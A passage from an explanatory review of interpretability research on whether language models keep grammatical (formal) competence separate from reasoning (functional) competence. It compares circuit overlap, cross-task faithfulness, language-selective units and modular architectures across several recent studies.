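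| Functional | Country to capital | France, whose capital, → Paris | 0.99% |
| Functional | Capital to country | The same task in reverse | 1.78% |

The five models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. All were base models, and they were the largest that the circuit-finding method could handle. Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples per task. For each circuit, they ranked the edges by estimated indirect effect and kept the fewest top-ranked ones that gave a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

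The method assumes that the models can do the tasks. Most accuracies are between 84% and 100%, but accuracy on the indirect-object task ranges from 55% to 79%, and OLMo got only 42% on entity tracking. The circuits found in these cases are for tasks the models do less reliably.

### How much the circuits overlap

If a model had a separate network for formal competence, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 across the two groups. The formal circuits overlap slightly more with one another, but far less than they would if one network served all five formal tasks.

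These values are well above chance. To estimate chance overlap, Hanna and colleagues built random circuits that, like real ones, run from input to output and have a few important edges at each component. The IoU between a real circuit and a random one was mostly below 0.02.

The practical maximum IoU is also well below 1. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country are nearly the same task, yet their circuits have an IoU of only 0.43. In Llama-3, rewording the greater-than task to be about prices or a rising sequence of numbers gave IoUs between 0.25 and 0.31. Compared with these values, 0.15 is modest but not negligible.

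Differences in circuit size also limit overlap, most of all between formal tasks. The highest IoU a pair could reach is its smaller average circuit size divided by its larger one. Across the pairs in the table, the median ceiling is about 0.33 for formal pairs, 0.46 for mixed pairs and 0.55 for functional pairs, yet the formal pairs have the highest median overlap. These figures are rough because they come from averages over five models, but they suggest that the raw medians understate how similar the formal circuits are.

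A more basic problem is that the design may miss a general language network if there is one. The circuit excludes anything the model does identically for "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", even if the model needs it to process any sentence. Neuroscientists use a much broader contrast to find the brain's language network, usually sentences against lists of non-words. Low overlap between formal circuits is good evidence that the model makes these particular grammatical choices in different places, but weaker evidence that the choices don't depend on shared language mechanisms.

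### The two misplaced tasks

Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their patterns of overlap were. The two capital-city tasks formed one group. The indirect-object, entity-tracking and colored-objects tasks formed another, with an average IoU of 0.27, perhaps because all three require tracking a situation. The wug test, subject-verb agreement and negative polarity formed a third, purely formal group. But greater-than then joined the formal group, and hypernymy the situation-tracking one.

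Hypernymy, the relation between "rose" and "flower", is a disputed case. Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings as formal competence and general knowledge about concepts as functional, and "Roses are a type of flower" could be either. Hanna and colleagues support the formal reading with an experiment on synonymy, a closely related relation, in which the brain's language network responded when people judged whether swapping in a synonym had changed a sentence's meaning. Against that reading, they cite researchers who see little difference between word meaning and world knowledge, and others who place hypernymy closer to reasoning.

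If hypernymy is really functional, its position in the grouping makes sense. But Hanna and colleagues note that this leaves greater-than unexplained, since comparing years is not a grammatical task. It would also be circular to reclassify a task because of where its circuit falls and then count the result as support for the division.

Circuit size may better explain the hypernymy and greater-than cases, because IoU tends to be higher for circuits of similar size. Hypernymy has the largest circuit, close in size to that of entity tracking, while greater-than has a small one, close in size to that of subject-verb agreement. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by recall instead, hypernymy joined the formal tasks. Greater-than stayed with them, and the two capital-city tasks joined more loosely, so recall does not divide the tasks cleanly either.

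### Is the overlap just shared language?

Because the functional tasks are also written in English, their circuits might contain a formal circuit for reading the sentence, which would create overlap even if the reasoning happened elsewhere. One way to check is recall, the share of one circuit that another contains. Most other circuits contain much of the small circuits for gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement, but less of those for hypernymy and negative polarity. The hypernymy circuit covers many functional circuits better than they cover it. These results rule out full containment, but they are weak evidence about partial containment because large circuits have high recall for small ones whatever the tasks are.

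As a more direct check, Hanna and colleagues removed the sentences from every functional task, leaving a bare format such as "1842 < 18" for greater-than and "orange textbook, red puzzle, purple cup; textbook:" for colored objects. They ran these versions only on Llama-3, because they were hard for smaller models. Overlap with the formal tasks was still low but above zero. An earlier preprint by Hanna and colleagues included only two tests of this kind, simple arithmetic and repeating a random token. Their average IoU with the formal tasks was 0.09.

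These results make it unlikely that English sentences cause the overlap. They don't completely separate language from reasoning, since most of the bare versions still contain English words whose meanings the model has to use. The arithmetic circuit also contains only 0.15% of edges, so its IoU with a circuit containing 2% could not exceed 0.08.

Raising the faithfulness threshold from 85% to 90% gave the same results, with hypernymy and greater-than still in the wrong groups. Building circuits from whole components instead of edges also gave the same results. Circuits built from individual neurons generally overlapped little. The component and neuron comparisons are less informative than the edge comparison because their circuits are much larger, typically between a fifth and two fifths of the model. Two random circuits that each contained a quarter of the model's parts would have an IoU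 of about 0.14.

### The parts that every circuit contains

A few edges belong to every circuit in a given model. Of these, 69% connect two MLPs and 96% involve at least one MLP, although the models have far more attention heads than MLPs. Every MLP is in every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". The shared edges run through all the layers, which does not fit an explanation they had considered, that the shared parts might do early work, such as assembling words from tokens, before the tasks diverge.

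Hanna and colleagues say that the backbone accounts for most of the overlap, but excluding it lowers the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, which doesn't clearly support their claim. It is also unclear what they excluded. They report that the circuits shrank to half their size or less. Removing only the edges common to all circuits would not do this to the hypernymy circuit, which has 4.75% of the model's edges, because the common edges cannot outnumber those in the smallest circuit, which has 0.40%. They may have removed the MLPs and all their edges. The remaining overlap would then be between attention heads, and about as large as before.

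Sharing an MLP is weak evidence that two tasks share a computation. Each MLP counts as a single part of a circuit, but it contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use entirely different ones. Other researchers have described MLPs as assembling words, storing facts or doing work specific to one task. Even a single attention head can serve unrelated purposes, and Hanna and colleagues did not try to exclude such overlap. They argue that brain studies do not exclude it either, yet still find the language network separate from others, so models should meet the same standard. That standard is fair for comparing models with brains, but it means that an IoU above zero between a formal and a functional task shows only that both use some of the same components, not that they use them in the same way.

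## Whether one task's circuit can do another task

Intersection over union counts every shared part equally, however much or little it contributes to the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore also compared circuits by what they can do, by running each task on the circuits for all the others. For example, this is how one would test the subject-verb agreement circuit on the wug test, which asks for the plural of an invented noun:

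1. Run the full model on the corrupted wug input, which calls for "trult", and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean input, which calls for "trults", but give every edge outside the *agreement* circuit its stored value.
3. Compute faithfulness as before, using the wug test's own metric.

The result is the agreement circuit's cross-task faithfulness on the wug test. Swapping the two tasks can change the result, because the agreement circuit might work on the wug test even if the wug circuit doesn't work on agreement.

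### Where overlap and performance disagree

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced this comparison in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which studied circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, an early and much weaker model. The circuits for hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and for naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.58, counting attention heads and MLPs. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. The circuits for two versions of the greater-than task had a similar IoU of 0.64, and each did the other's task well.

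Across all pairs, the two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.86. They diverged when overlap was moderate, partly because the hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others and so more likely to contain what another task needs. IoU is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this. Recall might have predicted the scores better.

Which parts two circuits share also matters. In the same 2024 study, Hanna and colleagues found that an older search method produced agreement circuits that recovered none of GPT-2's performance until they had 1,000 edges. Other methods avoided this failure by scoring the edge from the input to the first MLP highly. A circuit can therefore contain many of the right parts and still fail because it lacks one edge.

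### Results for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues report a median cross-task faithfulness of 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks for the five larger models in the 2026 article. Between formal and functional tasks, the medians are 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

The differences are in the predicted direction, but all of these values are very small. In the article's toy example, the full model scores 3.51 on the wug test and the corrupted run scores −2.41. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 would score about −1.76, so it would still favor the wrong answer, "trult". It would need a faithfulness above 0.41 to favor "trults". Typically, then, one formal task's circuit cannot do another formal task, though it fails slightly less badly than a functional task's circuit would.

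Grouping the tasks gives the stronger edge-level evidence. For each task, Hanna and colleagues listed how well every circuit performed it, then grouped tasks with similar lists. All five formal tasks formed one group. Greater-than, indirect object, colored objects and entity tracking formed another, and the two capital-city tasks formed a third. Hypernymy and greater-than were now on the expected sides, whereas overlap had put them on the wrong ones. There are 462 ways to choose five tasks out of eleven, so a random group of five would be unlikely to contain exactly the formal ones. Raising the faithfulness threshold for the circuits from 85% to 90% gave the same division.

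The split between formal and functional tasks was clearer for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or of single neurons. Each circuit did visibly better on other tasks of its own kind, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other kind. The component circuits for negative polarity and subject-verb agreement did each other's tasks and also did fairly well on the wug test and gendered pronouns. Among the neuron circuits, the similarity was spread more evenly over the formal tasks. Grouping the tasks again separated all the formal ones from all the functional ones.

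These circuits are far larger than the edge circuits, though. A circuit that keeps a quarter of the model will often include parts that another task needs, so higher scores are expected. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much size alone raises the scores.

The formal component circuits average 26.5% of the model and the functional ones 26.1%, so size does not explain the split. The split is probably real, but it is clearest in circuits too large to count as a localised mechanism.

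### Which measure to trust

Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring overlap is closer to the practice of brain researchers, who locate the regions for two functions and check whether they coincide. They still argue for cross-task faithfulness, because missing an important edge lowers the score much more than missing a trivial one. One could instead weight the overlap by each edge's indirect effect, but the estimates of these effects are better for ranking edges than for measuring how large the effects are. In their pilot experiments with weighted measures, all pairs of circuits came out about equally similar.

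The best support for their choice comes from pairs of tasks that should share a mechanism. In Llama-3, the circuits for the worded greater-than task and its bare version ("1842 < 18") overlap very little, yet cross-task faithfulness is high. Most of the other functional circuits also have faithfulness close to 1 on the bare versions of their tasks, although no pair has an IoU much above 0.5. If the circuits for two versions of one task can overlap so little, low overlap between different tasks is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ.

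Hanna and colleagues also point to a parallel in psychology, where researchers infer that two tasks draw on the same resources if people perform worse when doing both at once. The parallel is loose because interference shows competition for something both tasks need, while cross-task faithfulness measures whether the parts used for one task are enough to perform another. Two tasks could both need attention even if neither task's mechanism could perform the other task.

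Hanna and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure, which is that a circuit can score well by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. They include such parts when they build a circuit for its own task, but they have no such safeguard when they run the circuit on a different task. They reply that if formal circuits shared mainly the helpful parts, this would still amount to a formal network, which seems reasonable.

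Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A high score shows that one task's circuit can largely do another task. But the GPT-2 result shows that a score near zero could mean either that the mechanisms are unrelated or that they are nearly identical and a crucial link is missing. A model could also use the same mechanism to detect a plural noun in two grammatical tasks but different ones to produce "are" and "trults", and the circuit for one task would then fail at the other. The medians of 0.01 and 0.05 are therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they appear.

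### Several circuits for one task

If another task's circuit can do a task as well as the task's own circuit, the model has more than one way to do it, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This counts against modules in the strict sense, where a module is both necessary and sufficient for a task, because the model doesn't need either circuit if the other is enough.

From their results, Hanna and colleagues conclude that there is no single formal module that every formal task requires. They propose instead a loose pool of formal mechanisms, different combinations of which can solve the same task. This would explain why formal circuits share few edges yet can do similar sets of tasks. They also cite work on self-repair, in which parts that had seemed unimportant take over when researchers ablate a task's circuit.

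The edge-level results do not establish degeneracy, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 is not sufficient for the task. The component and neuron circuits are better candidates, but two large circuits might both succeed because they contain the same small, indispensable core. To rule this out, one could remove the parts that only the task's own circuit has, then the parts that only the other circuit has, and check each time that the model can still do the task. One would also have to remove the parts they share. If the model could still do the task, neither circuit would be necessary. It is plausible that the tasks draw on a pool of formal mechanisms, but the simpler claim that they share some mechanisms fits the same data with fewer assumptions.

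### Looking for a language network as neuroscientists do

A rival approach uses the contrast that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied it to 18 models in *The LLM Language Network*, the published version of the 2024 search mentioned earlier. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. Each number in that output is a unit, and they ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for non-words. Llama-3 8B has 131,072 units, so its top 1% is about 1,300.

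They then removed the top units in ten models by setting them to zero. Removing 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when they removed the same number of random units. With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" with a random 1% removed. The selected units also responded more to language than to arithmetic or computer code, and small sets of them generally predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did.

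This shows that the units matter for language, but not that language is separate from thought. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it cannot do any task posed in words. People with global aphasia can still do arithmetic, but there is no equivalent test for a model that takes only text. The same method gave mixed results for other abilities. It found units specialised for demanding reasoning in three of ten models, and units for reasoning about other people's beliefs in four.

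Hanna and colleagues object that the damage may come from zeroing a few outlier neurons with activations up to 20 times those of their neighbours. This objection seems overstated as it applies to how units were selected. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between conditions by the variability of the measurements. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both, so the t-statistic stays the same and large activations alone do not get a unit selected. The concern about zeroing is stronger, because if outliers do respond differently to sentences and non-words, removing them could do great damage, and a small random sample of units would seldom include them.

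Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the same kind of ranking with controls that address both concerns. They looked for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. When they split the sentences for a phenomenon in half, the units they found in each half overlapped by 63% to 95%. They then took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly chance, whereas outliers that get selected whatever the contrast would have appeared in both halves again.

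Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing activations with their average, a gentler change, also did more damage than doing the same to random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. These controls make the outlier explanation less likely for this method in general, but they don't rule it out for AlKhamissi and colleagues' original contrast, since some outliers might respond specifically to strings of non-words.

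The method looks less reliable for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested it on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the units it selected did not hurt performance significantly more than removing control units. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Units selected for mathematics also mattered more for social reasoning than those selected for social reasoning. These failures show that a contrast that works in the brain may not work in a model. They do not refute the earlier language result, because Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units.

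The choice of importance measure can also change the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. One measure reliably located Chinese units but mostly not English ones, and another reversed this asymmetry.

### Is the formal pool mainly agreement?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units for different grammatical phenomena. Pairs of phenomena within determiner-noun agreement ("this man", "these men") shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% within subject-verb agreement and 23% within agreement between a noun and a reflexive such as "herself". Each of these categories also shared 8% to 10% of its units with the rest of the grammar, more than most other categories did. Outside agreement, the average within a category was below 14%, and phenomena involving quantifiers or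 irregular forms shared no more units with their own category than with others. Different types of agreement also shared units in Russian and Chinese.

This suggests a narrower interpretation of Hanna and colleagues' formal group. Subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns are both agreement tasks, and the wug test requires a noun to agree with a numeral, so a mechanism for agreement could explain much of their similarity without any general formal mechanism. Negative polarity is the best evidence against this, because choosing between "never" and "ever" is not agreement, yet its component circuit did well on all three of these tasks. Hypernymy is not agreement either, although the size of its circuit may help it do other tasks. With only five formal tasks, it is hard to tell whether they share only agreement mechanisms or something broader. Testing more formal tasks that don't involve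 agreement would help.

### Larger models and built-in modules

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They argue that Hanna and colleagues' single "functional" category combines abilities that the brain handles in separate systems. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated the importance of every MLP neuron and kept the top 0.1%. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains.

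They also tested whether a second task depends on the first task's parts, whereas Hanna and colleagues tested whether those parts are enough to do it. They replaced the activations of the first task's top neurons with values from an alternative version of the input and measured the drop in accuracy on the second task.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop on tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
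|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The replacement method could produce some of this selectivity by itself. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural will probably have similar values for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping those values changes little. However, this explanation does not cover the similar results Han and colleagues got when they set the neurons to zero or to their average.

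The choice of language tasks is a bigger concern. Five of the eight test agreement, and three of those are versions of determiner-noun agreement, so the strong effects within language may again largely reflect agreement. The low damage to other domains is more informative. It contrasts sharply with AlKhamissi and colleagues' result, probably because the two studies removed different things. The neurons a model needs to read a sentence at all are different from those it uses to choose between "is" and "are". Han and colleagues have therefore shown that models make grammatical choices separately from reasoning, but not that all language processing is separate.

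Model size may explain why Han and colleagues found a clearer division than Hanna and colleagues did. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. But the methods also differ. Han and colleagues compared equally small sets of the most important neurons, while Hanna and colleagues kept as many parts as each task needed. Running both methods on the same models would show which difference matters.

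Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have some modularity by design because they send each token through only some of their parts. Developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency. Han and colleagues cite one attempt to give the experts brain-like specialisations, AlKhamissi and others' *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They say it preserved reasoning performance and made the models easier to interpret and steer. Preserving performance falls short of the improvement on functional tasks that Mahowald and colleagues had hoped separation would bring.
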